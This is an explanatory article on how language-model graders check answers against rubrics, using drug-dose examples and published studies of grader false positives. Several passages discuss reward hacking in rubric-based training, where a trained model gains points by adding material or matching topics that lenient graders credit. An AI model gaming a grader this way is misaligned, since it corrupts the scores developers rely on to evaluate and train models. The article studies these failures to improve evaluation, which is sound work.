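# Checking that a criterion is mentioned versus checking that it is correctly fulfilled: how AI graders apply rubrics

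## What does a grader do when it checks an answer against a rubric?

Language models now grade much of what other language models write, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one question or task. Each criterion is a single requirement, such as that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and usually has a weight. The grader, also called a "judge" or "verifier" in the literature, is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Its decision on one criterion is a verdict. Developers add up the verdicts to get a score, which they use to compare models or as the reward when they train one.

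An answer can mention everything a criterion covers and still be wrong, for example by naming the right drug but giving the wrong dose. If the grader still marks the criterion as met, it may have misread or overlooked part of the answer, it may lack the medical knowledge to recognize the error, or the criterion may have required only that the drug be mentioned. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of how grading works.

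### Why anyone grades this way

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into written standards that another examiner can apply. Some school rubrics produce one overall mark and others score several qualities separately. Many rubrics for language models go further and break quality into yes-or-no statements, so the grader only has to decide whether each one holds, not to what degree.

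A short script can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result, or a program with a test suite, but advice to a worried parent has no answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common workaround, which is to train a separate reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. According to the paper, this requires a great many comparisons, and the reward model tends to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. The paper instead proposes writing down what a good answer to each question must do and having a grader check each answer against that list.

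Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had already built a test on that principle. Their *HealthBench* pairs 5,000 health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each one, about 48,000 in all. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for some 20,000 medical prompts from reference answers, which they took to be correct.

One of those rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 milliequivalents (40 × 65 × 0.3), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting too fast is also harmful. Applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have a weight of 5, and explaining why the first dose is only partial has a weight of 4. One criterion has a weight of −1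 and describes the fault of giving the full dose without mentioning the risks of overcorrection.

### One grading call

Several later projects reuse or adapt HealthBench's grading prompt, and *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a mental-health subset of the benchmark, reprints it word for word. Each call to the grader handles one criterion. Software inserts the conversation, ending with the answer being graded, and then the criterion. The instructions and a few short worked examples follow. The prompt has no place for a reference answer or the rest of the rubric.

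The grader returns a short data record. Its first field, "explanation", gives reasons in prose, and its second, "criteria_met", holds true or false. Only the second field is used in the score. A language model writes its output in order, so the reasons come before the verdict and can influence it, but they are a poor guide to how the model reached it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), whose grading software also requires a reason with every verdict, warn in *Autorubric* that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact.

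For the bicarbonate question, one call would contain the question, the answer and the criterion about explaining the partial dose. The next would pair the same question and answer with the criterion about the formula, and so on for each criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench in which a rubric has roughly 13 criteria, so grading one answer takes about 13 calls. Occasionally the reply is not readable data, and Hisada and colleagues repeat the call up to ten times. If every attempt fails, they leave that answer out of the model's score rather than count the missing verdict as "not met".

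The grade depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. If a criterion has several parts, all of them must hold, so an answer that gets three of four parts right earns no points. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of grading failures in medical benchmarks, splits such criteria into separate items that share the points equally. It predicts that scores will rise where the original criterion required every part, because answers can then earn partial credit.

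An exception applies when a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including": the answer does not have to give every example listed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a criterion that lists three ways to save electricity, where an answer that offers only LED bulbs passes. HealthBench's own illustration goes further and accepts an example that is not on the list. The criterion asks for a statement that iron tablets can cause unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects such as nausea, vomiting and constipation, and an answer that mentions only cramps passes. This is sensible, since whoever wrote the criterion presumably meant the listed side effects as illustrations, but it requires the grader to know that iron does cause cramps.

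Some criteria carry negative points because they describe a fault. For these, the grader has to report whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good. In the prompt's example, a user asks if smoking is good for you, the answer says it is bad, and the criterion reads "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct verdict is false, but the grader has to know already that smoking is harmful, because the prompt doesn't supply that fact. Graders seem to get this reversal wrong easily, since *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, devotes a long passage of its grading prompt to it. The passage includes a warning that a negative criterion may describe features of a good answer only to explain what the fault is.

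Mahmoud and colleagues put all of a rubric's criteria into a single call, which is cheaper than making one call per criterion. When they tried one criterion at a time on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. But Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that grading criteria in batches lowers accuracy. This may be because their graders had to read long texts, with research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and coding logs averaging 49,400.

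The names of the verdicts vary too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) defines "met" to mean that the thing the criterion describes is present in the submission. In *CoCA* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, the grader answers "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT". The prompt defines PRESENT to mean that the criterion is satisfied, so the label alone need not mislead a grader, but the everyday meaning of "present" also covers a bad explanation of the partial dose.

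### From verdicts to a score

Mahmoud and colleagues compute the score of an answer like this:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

Every weight counts as its absolute value here, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. For example, an answer graded on four criteria from the bicarbonate rubric might do the arithmetic correctly and recommend 150 milliequivalents but never explain why the first dose is partial.

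| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | met | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | 5 | met | 5 |
| Explains that a partial first dose avoids the complications of overcorrection | 4 | not met | 0 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | −1 | not met | 1 |

The answer earns 11 points out of 15, or 0.73. If it had included the words "partial correction" but justified them by the price of the drug, a grader that checks only for the phrase would wrongly mark the third criterion as met and raise the score to 15 out of 15.

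HealthBench instead adds up the points of all criteria met, including negative ones, and divides by the positive points available, so the answer in the table would score 10 out of 14, or 0.71. The two methods differ more when faults weigh more. An answer that gets only the formula right and prescribes the full dose with no warning scores 5/15 (0.33) under Mahmoud's method and 4/14 (0.29) under HealthBench's. If the fault's weight is raised to −10, a value that occurs in HealthBench, the scores become 0.21 and −0.36. HealthBench allows a negative score for a single answer and clips only a model's average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1, whereas the *Autorubric* software clips each answer's score. Scores from different formulas should not be compared directly.

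Gunjal and colleagues do without negative weights by phrasing each fault as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"), so the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version did best in their experiments, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on ratings without a rubric, but it leaves no verdicts on individual criteria to check.

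Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise the grader's score. For each prompt, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a batch of answers, and the grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the batch average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Gunjal and Mahmoud both use batches of 16 answers and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization.

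### Counting wrong verdicts

A grader produces a false positive when it marks an unmet criterion as met, and a false negative when it marks a met criterion as unmet. Peng and colleagues give a condensed example of a false positive, based on a real case. A coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule by name. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The grader marked it as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was true but irrelevant to whether it had disclosed its instructions.

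A false positive gives an answer undeserved credit when the criterion is positive, but takes points away for a fault that isn't there when the criterion is negative.

Researchers need a reference verdict to judge whether a grader's verdict is wrong. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people label every item independently and then settled the disagreements. Mahmoud and colleagues had far too many verdicts for that, so they used the joint verdict of a reference panel of three stronger graders from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Human labels also have limits, since even physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion.

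The obvious measure of a grader is raw agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the standard. This measure overrates a lenient grader when most criteria are met. For example, two graders might check an answer that meets 80 of 100 criteria. One marks every criterion as met. The other wrongly marks 4 met criteria as missed and 10 missed criteria as met, so it catches half of the misses.

| Measure | Marks everything met | Catches half of the misses |
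|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

By raw agreement the two look much alike, although the first has done no checking at all.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging a grader's accuracy on the criteria that are met (95% for the second grader) and its accuracy on those that are not (50%). Random guessing and always answering "met" both score 50%.

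Macro-F1 also gives both kinds equal weight, but it takes into account how often each verdict is right when the grader gives it. Of the second grader's 14 "not met" verdicts, 10 are right, so its precision is 71%. Those 10 are half of the 20 real misses, so its recall is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either number is low, and here it is 0.59. The same calculation for "met" gives 0.92, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. *RecurSE* (2026), a paper on training graders, explains that HealthBench's official version, "balanced F1", compares the grader with each physician's label in turn instead of with a majority vote.

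Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The second grader says "met" 86% of the time, and 80% of the criteria are met, so choosing at random at that rate would produce 71.6% agreement. The actual agreement is also 86%. Kappa divides the gain over chance (14.4 points) by the largest possible gain (28.4 points), which gives 0.51. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and higher ones as "almost perfect".

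The gap between a grader and human reviewers can look smaller in raw agreement than in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. The grader agreed with one of those reviewers on 89.5%, but with a kappa of only 0.69. Most of the grader's errors were false positives.

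False-positive percentages are not always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. The second grader's 10 false positives are 10% of all its verdicts but 50% of the criteria that the answer missed. Mahmoud and colleagues report shares of all verdicts. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two graders they trained with, had 82.9% agreement with the panel, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. Since only some of the criteria were unmet, the share of unmet criteria that this grader let through must be higher than 10.3%.

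## How does mentioning something differ from getting it right?

Counting false positives requires first deciding how much an answer must do to meet a criterion. An answer may omit the topic, or name it without saying anything about it. It may make the kind of claim the criterion is about but get it wrong or leave part of it out. Even a true and complete claim may be wrong for the patient in question, or the answer may contradict it later. From here on, a mention means only that the topic or phrase appears in the answer, while fulfilment means that the answer does what the criterion's author wanted, completely and correctly.

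Drug doses are a convenient example because the right answer is a number. Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that affects the airway, breathing or circulation, and its main treatment is adrenaline (epinephrine) injected into a muscle. *Special circumstances Guidelines* (Deakin, Benson Clarke and colleagues, 2025), which contains the current Resuscitation Council UK (RCUK) guideline, recommends giving 500 micrograms from a 1 mg per mL solution as soon as anaphylaxis is suspected, and repeating the dose if the patient has not improved within five minutes.

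### One dose, five answers

Suppose a clinician asks how to treat an adult with anaphylaxis, and the rubric has one criterion about the adrenaline dose. The rubric writer could word it as "discusses dosing", "gives the correct dose" or "states that the dose is 500 micrograms". The table shows how a careful grader who knows the guideline should judge five answers.

| What the answer says about the dose | How far it gets | "Discusses dosing" | "Gives the correct dose" | "States that the dose is 500 micrograms" |
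|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Topic absent | not met | not met | not met |
| "Inject the right dose" | Topic named | met | not met | not met |
| "Inject 5 mg" | Claim stated, but ten times too high | met | not met | not met |
| "Inject 500 micrograms" | Claim true and right for this patient | met | met | met |
| "Inject 500 micrograms", and later "draw up 5 mL of the 1 mg/mL solution" | Claim true, then contradicted | met | not met | met, if read literally |

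Two of these verdicts are debatable. A strict grader might say that "the right dose" names dosing without discussing it. The last verdict in the table is also doubtful, because five milliliters of that solution contain 5 mg, so the answer gives two doses, one ten times the other. A grader has to do a small multiplication to notice this. The answer still contains the required statement, so an author who wants such an answer to fail should add "and gives no other dose" to the criterion. A grader also needs arithmetic to recognize that "0.5 mg" is correct, and one that looks for the characters "500" would reject it.

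A student can mention something without claiming it. Someone who writes "Never inject 500 micrograms" gives the right figure but rejects it. Under the German grading prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of students' answers, negations, rhetorical questions and content that the student explicitly rejects do not count as mentions. Synonyms, standard abbreviations and obvious typing errors are acceptable as long as the meaning is beyond doubt, and the grader should choose "false" in borderline cases.

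A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences among the failures. With the 500-microgram wording, silence, "the right dose" and 5 mg all come out as "not met", although only the last could lead someone to inject ten times too much. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) at Meta avoid this in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, which introduces a benchmark called GAMUT. Their grader chooses among four verdicts (met, partially met, missing and contradicted), and within each level of importance the score is:

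score = (met + 0.5 × partially met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partially met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

A rubric might have three equally important criteria: the dose, injection into muscle, and a repeat after five minutes. An answer that gets the last two right but omits the dose scores 2/3, or 0.67. An answer that gets them right but wrongly gives the dose as 5 mg scores (2 − 2) ÷ (2 + 2), which is 0. An ordinary yes-or-no rubric would give both answers 0.67.

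### Three causes of undeserved credit

The 5 mg answer can earn credit under every one of the three wordings, for a different reason each time.

If the criterion is "states that the dose is 500 micrograms", the grader is given the correct figure. It can then mark a wrong dose as "met" only through careless matching, where it finds adrenaline and a dose in the answer but does not check that the dose is the same.

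If the criterion is "gives the correct dose" and neither it nor the question states that dose, a grader without that knowledge can tell only that the answer gives a dose and sounds sure of it. The grader can therefore pass a wrong answer even after reading it carefully.

If the criterion is "discusses dosing", then "met" is the right verdict. A better grader would give the same verdict, because the criterion requires only a mention.

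Comparing a grader with human experts can reveal false positives caused by careless matching or missing knowledge. It won't reveal the weakness of the criterion "discusses dosing", because experts who apply that wording faithfully will also pass the 5 mg answer, so the grader can agree with them perfectly and still reward dangerous advice.

It is hard to tell whether a grader matched the criterion carelessly or lacked the knowledge to check it. If it wrongly marks "gives the correct dose" as met, it may have skipped over the number or not known the right one. One test is to write the correct dose into the criterion and grade the answer again. If the error goes away, the grader probably didn't know the dose, and if it stays, the grader probably isn't reading closely.

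Some grading prompts tell the grader to judge only what the criterion states. The one in *RubricArmor* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics, forbids the grader to add quality requirements or to let a failure unrelated to the criterion affect the verdict. These rules are reasonable because a grader free to apply its own standards would drift back toward the overall impression that the rubric was supposed to replace, and a single mistake could lose an answer points on every criterion. But a grader that follows them also has to pass the 5 mg answer under "discusses dosing", even though that dose is a tenfold overdose.

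Under the same prompt, the grader must judge an answer by what it does, not by whether it claims to comply. "Inject the right dose" should be treated this way, because it calls the dose right without stating a dose the grader can check.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways a rubric can fail, two of which matter here. "Ungrounded verification" means a criterion requires correctness without saying what to check against. In the paper's example, the task is to compute the totals of 30 invoices, and the rubric gives ten points for "Totals are correct" without listing the totals. "Hackability" means an answer can reach a top score through surface features, for instance when a rubric rewards at least ten pros and ten cons without checking whether they are relevant. It also covers rubrics that give credit for merely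 asserting that a place is "quiet" or has "fast Wi-Fi".

Aich and colleagues also tested whether a language model can spot such faults. They took 60 rubrics written by experts and had a model rewrite half of the criteria in each to introduce one known fault. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to pick the fault from a list of eight or answer that there was none. It misclassified all 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification. The model labeled far too many rubrics "misaligned", so it may have detected a fault in some of these but picked the wrong name. Still, the result gives little reason to rely on a model to proofread a rubric.

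### Writing the answer into the criterion

A self-contained criterion states the correct content, so the grader does not need to know it. *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, makes this a rule for its rubric writers, who should write "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" rather than "Calculates the length of side AB". Under the writing rules in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a criterion about the capital of Canada should likewise name Ottawa. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, requires every criterion to include all the information needed to score an answer. Gunjal and colleagues want each item to be usable by a person or a model without domain knowledge.

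When a criterion states the correct value, the grader only has to compare the answer with it. To reject "5 mg" when the criterion specifies 500 micrograms, a grader needs to convert units but doesn't need medical training. Sometimes a program can make the comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the system extracts a value from the answer wherever the task allows it, and ordinary code compares that value with a known target. Criteria that still require an understanding of language are classed as "fuzzy". The paper rules out having a model judge whether the answer is correct and then having code confirm that the judgment reads "true", because the code would only be checking the model's opinion.

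A criterion that gives only a figure is often too vague for a grader to check correctly. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating and refining rubrics, gives the example "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x". P/E is the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings per share. A grader that sees only this criterion and the answer can't tell which company or year the figure refers to. The improved version names T-Mobile USA and the year ended December 31, 2024.

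The criterion "States that the dose is 500 micrograms" has a similar flaw because it doesn't specify the patient or the setting. According to RCUK's *Guidance* on anaphylaxis, most auto-injectors prescribed for adults deliver only 300 micrograms. An answer that tells a patient asking from home to use their own auto-injector and gives its dose is sensible, but it would fail this criterion.

A wrong answer can also pass. Once a patient's heart has stopped, the body may not absorb adrenaline reliably from a muscle, so RCUK considers the injection unlikely to help, and attempts to give it may interrupt resuscitation. The American Heart Association's *Part 10* (2025) likewise warns that the standard dose into a muscle may bring no benefit in cardiac arrest. An answer that recommends 500 micrograms into the thigh of such a patient would still pass, because it states the right figure, though for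 the wrong case. To catch this, the criterion would need clumsier wording in which every part excludes a wrong answer, something like "recommends 500 micrograms of adrenaline into the muscle for an adult with anaphylaxis who is not in cardiac arrest".

All of this means that the rubric's author, rather than the grader, has to know the correct answer. If the author copies a wrong or outdated figure, the grader will reject correct answers, yet its agreement with the rubric will look excellent. *PRBench* also requires criteria to be correct and free of misconceptions, which is hard to ensure.

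### Where a stated answer is not enough

A criterion can list every correct answer when there are only a few, such as the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, an example in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. But a question about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient may have more good answers than anyone can list. For a short list of essential examples, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues would write "mention at least 2 of the following" and name, say, seven dishes. The grader then only has to compare names, so any dish outside the list leaves the score unchanged, whether it is authentic or invented. Adding "such as" would let other authentic dishes count, but the grader would then have to know which ones are authentic, as happened with cramps and iron tablets in HealthBench's grading prompt.

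Reasoning is harder to check than a list or its order. An answer about how an everyday object reached its modern form can get each stage right but put the stages in the wrong order, and GAMUT checks the order separately. With an explanation, however, even if the bicarbonate rubric included the reason the first dose should be partial, the grader would still have to decide whether a differently worded answer gives the same reason or only sounds similar.

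In law, the reasoning may deserve more credit than the conclusion. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, proposes awarding points for arguments and for legal requirements met, not for the result alone. Its rubric has separate paths for alternative solutions, and the grader judges follow-on errors against the candidate's own earlier decision. So if a candidate wrongly decides that a contract is valid, the grader must work out what would follow if it were. A rubric's author can prepare for the most likely mistakes, but hardly for all of them.

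Errors can also lie outside the criterion. An answer might give the dose as 500 micrograms and recommend injecting it into a vein. RCUK warns that in a patient whose heart is beating, this can cause excessively high blood pressure and abnormal heart rhythms, and that only experienced specialists should do it. The answer would still meet a criterion that covers only the dose. The rubric writer can add the route, but the next answer may get the route right and wrongly advise waiting half an hour before a second injection. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover every such error, but to apply it the grader must know whether each statement in the answer is true. Self-contained criteria were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

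### What real rubrics reward

To see how common each kind of criterion is, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what each requires the grader to check. The criteria were written for 500 prompts and came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics that the researchers also used for training. They then applied the same scheme to HealthBench's physician-written criteria. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, while absence criteria reward it for not containing something, such as false statements. The examples below are from RubricHub, slightly shortened.

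| Kind of criterion | Example | Weight in RubricHub | Weight in HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| List | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises consulting a healthcare provider before acting | 8.4% | 18.6% |
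| Style and communication | Uses clear language that a layperson can understand | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

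The boundaries between these categories are rough, so the percentages are approximate. Among the HealthBench examples, a criterion about the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions is classed as a list, though it reads more like a specific assertion. "Gives the correct dose" has no obvious place in the scheme, because the response has to state a dose and the grader has to work out whether it is correct.

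They also don't mean that an answer could earn 90% of the weight in RubricHub just by mentioning things. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that an answer can satisfy criteria about facts by listing relevant content, even if no one checks that it is correct. That argument fits criteria that only require mentioning a topic, which carry just 3.3% of the weight, but it fits criteria that require a specific assertion much less well. For example, an answer stating that plasma volume rises less than red cell mass names both quantities but still fails the criterion if the grader reads it properly. Because these criteria state the required content, the main risk is that the grader matches answers to it carelessly. A grader's lack of knowledge is more of a risk with lists, because "at least three symptoms" does not specify which symptoms count.

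The presence criteria all test for particular content and largely ignore the rest of the answer. This matters most in training, where the policy can gain points by adding more material. With RubricHub's average weights, an answer could meet every presence criterion and constraint, make any number of false claims on other points, and lose only the 3.6% that depends on verified correctness.

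## How often do graders credit content that is partial, implied or only related?

When a grader wrongly marks a specific assertion as met, it has probably found something close to the required content without checking further. Researchers have measured how often this happens by comparing graders' decisions with those of stronger graders and with human labels.

### How much of the credit is undeserved

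Mahmoud and colleagues compared seven candidate graders with the majority verdict of their reference panel. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they were about to train, and covered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table shows five of the candidates, with false positives as a share of all verdicts. The estimates of undeserved credit come from the calculation after the table.

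| Grader | Medicine: agreement | False positives | Undeserved share of credit (estimate) | Science: agreement | False positives | Undeserved share of credit (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 17% | 93.0% | 4.1% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 18% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 25% | 90.4% | 8.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 36% | 75.8% | 19.8% | 44% |
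| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 61% | 67.5% | 31.0% | 52% |

A false-positive figure of about 10% sounds tolerable, but it matters how many criteria deserve credit in the first place. According to the panel, the small model's answers earned only about 25% of the available points in medicine before training, and 30% in science. So out of every 100 medical criteria, roughly 25 are met. GPT-4o-mini misses 6.8 of these and credits the other 18.2, but it also credits 10.3 that are not met:

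undeserved share of credit = 10.3 ÷ (25 − 6.8 + 10.3) = 10.3 ÷ 28.5 = 36%

This estimate is rough because the 25% comes from a separate set of 300 prompts, with heavier criteria counting for more and a criterion counting as met only if all three panel members agree. Averaging the members' verdicts instead gives about 29%, which lowers the undeserved share to 31%. Either way, about a third of the credit that GPT-4o-mini gives in medicine is for content that stronger graders reject.

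Because so few criteria are met, raw agreement favors strict graders. A grader that always answered "not met" would agree with the panel on about 75% of the medical criteria, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B does. That model is too lenient, marking about 61% of the criteria as met. GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but more of its errors are false positives, so a larger share of the credit it gives is undeserved.

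Each panel member agrees with the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so some of the 7% to 8% of verdicts on which GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B differ from the panel may reflect debatable criteria rather than mistakes. The panel also disagrees with human experts fairly often.

### Six ways of accepting too little

To find patterns in the false positives, Mahmoud and colleagues took four training runs and collected every case where the training grader gave credit and all three panel members refused it. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in two of the runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the other two. The researchers sorted the 53,447 cases into six types. The paper describes these types only in abstract terms, so the table illustrates them with invented examples based on the anaphylaxis and bicarbonate questions.

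| Type | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Recommends adrenaline and says to inject it into a muscle | Recommends adrenaline but gives no route |
| Incomplete list | 3.1% | Lists at least three signs of anaphylaxis | Lists two |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Says to repeat the dose after five minutes if the patient has not improved | "Keep watching the patient and be ready to act" |
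| Missing support | 16.6% | Recommends a partial first dose of bicarbonate because correcting too fast is harmful | Recommends a partial first dose but gives no reason |
| Substituted concept | 8.3% | Says to inject adrenaline into a muscle | Says to inject it under the skin |
| Topical match | 21.1% | States that the dose is 500 micrograms | Discusses the dose but gives it as 5 mg |

Missing conjuncts, incomplete lists, inferred content and missing support make up about 70% of the cases. These answers all leave something out, but everything they do say may be true. Only substituted concepts and topical matches, together about 29%, concern whether the content is right, and many of those answers may just be vague. According to one description in the paper, a grader "matched on surface topic relevance instead of verifying the specific claim". That would fit an answer that gives 5 mg, but also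 one that gives no dose. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the graders accepted incomplete answers more often than false ones.

But the way the cases were labeled may exaggerate this pattern. GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, wrote one sentence about each case, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned that sentence to a type. GPT-5.4 was given the criterion and the graders' explanations but not the answer itself. Its instructions were to name the structural requirement that the grader had failed to enforce and to leave out all subject matter. If a grader had accepted a wrong dose because it lacked the knowledge to recognize the error, GPT-5.4 would probably have called this a failure to verify the exact claim. The six types therefore can't show how many errors came from careless matching and how many from missing knowledge.

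GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the six types of error were nearly the same for both. The proportions were also similar in medicine and science, and stayed steady while the weak grader's errors increased during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect basic limits of checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. This is plausible, since any grader can overlook half of a two-part criterion. But the same two models labeled all the cases, using sentences with the subject matter removed, and that alone would make the proportions look more alike.

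### What human labels show

Peng and colleagues turned their human-labeled verdicts into a benchmark called RuVerBench. Of its 2,458 verdicts, 1,615 concern model-written research reports and 843 concern logs of coding assistants at work. Under the annotators' instructions, an output that discusses a related topic but omits a required qualifier, number or step does not meet the criterion. Annotators also may not assume that a criterion is met because the behavior seems reasonable.

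The graders' prompt for research reports is a little looser. It allows a "yes" if the report "adequately expresses the main content of the criterion", but not if it covers the criterion only partially. The scores below are balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
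| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best graders are about as accurate as people. The human figures are averages for two groups of annotators, who scored 95.4 and 93.6 on the reports and 94.8 and 86.2 on the logs. GPT-5.4 beat one of the groups on the logs. The comparison slightly favors the humans because the final labels came from their verdicts, so a mistake made by both groups would count as correct.

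GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of short medical and science answers but does much worse on the coding logs. The logs are far longer, and the evidence for one criterion may be in several places. On research reports, most graders check format more reliably than reasoning. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 95.1 on criteria about format and 86.4 on criteria about logic.

Peng and colleagues also examined leading graders' mistakes and found both false positives and false negatives. The false positives resemble those in the RubricHub cases. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, an F-test and industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted that a report used only information from 2019 to 2023 because the report stated that time frame, although the report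 also relied on evidence from outside those years.

Graders also add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources because it hadn't called them a *necessary* measure. Sometimes a grader replaces the criterion with a different rule. One criterion required a coding assistant to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a reply in English because the user had written in English.

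The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues may also have added requirements like these, which would make a grader that applies the criterion correctly appear lenient. Counting only cases that all three panel members reject reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

RuVerBench is also easier than many rubrics in real use. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on missing outside information (such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" figures with no date or source), called for a subjective preference, or combined several independent conditions. They dropped about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. Since annotators and graders decide from the material in front of them, the benchmark measures how accurately a grader reads and measures little of its subject knowledge. Removing combined criteria also excludes many cases where one of several required conditions could be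 missing, which was the most common failure in the RubricHub cases.

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for difficult cases. Their criteria test whether an answer follows instructions, for example by keeping to a format or staying in a role. Four graders checked each answer against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The graders then checked the disputed criteria one at a time. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the Easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the graders' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed became the Hard set.

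GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their grader, has a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the Easy set but only 56.0% on the Hard set, not much better than guessing. GPT-OSS-120B falls from 89.6% to 75.9%. o3 has the best score on the Hard set, 84.8%, but it helped set the labels.

These figures are not error rates for ordinary criteria, because even the Easy cases had divided the graders at first. The labels are also uncertain. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, so a grader that always agreed with people might score only about 85%.

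Pan and colleagues found a large benefit from checking one criterion at a time. On a mixture of Easy and Hard cases, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it checked the whole list in one call, giving reasons before its verdicts both times. Mahmoud and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two methods on medical answers. The way Pan and colleagues' cases were chosen may explain part of the discrepancy. Cases entered the benchmark because graders had disagreed while checking whole lists, which puts that method at a disadvantage.

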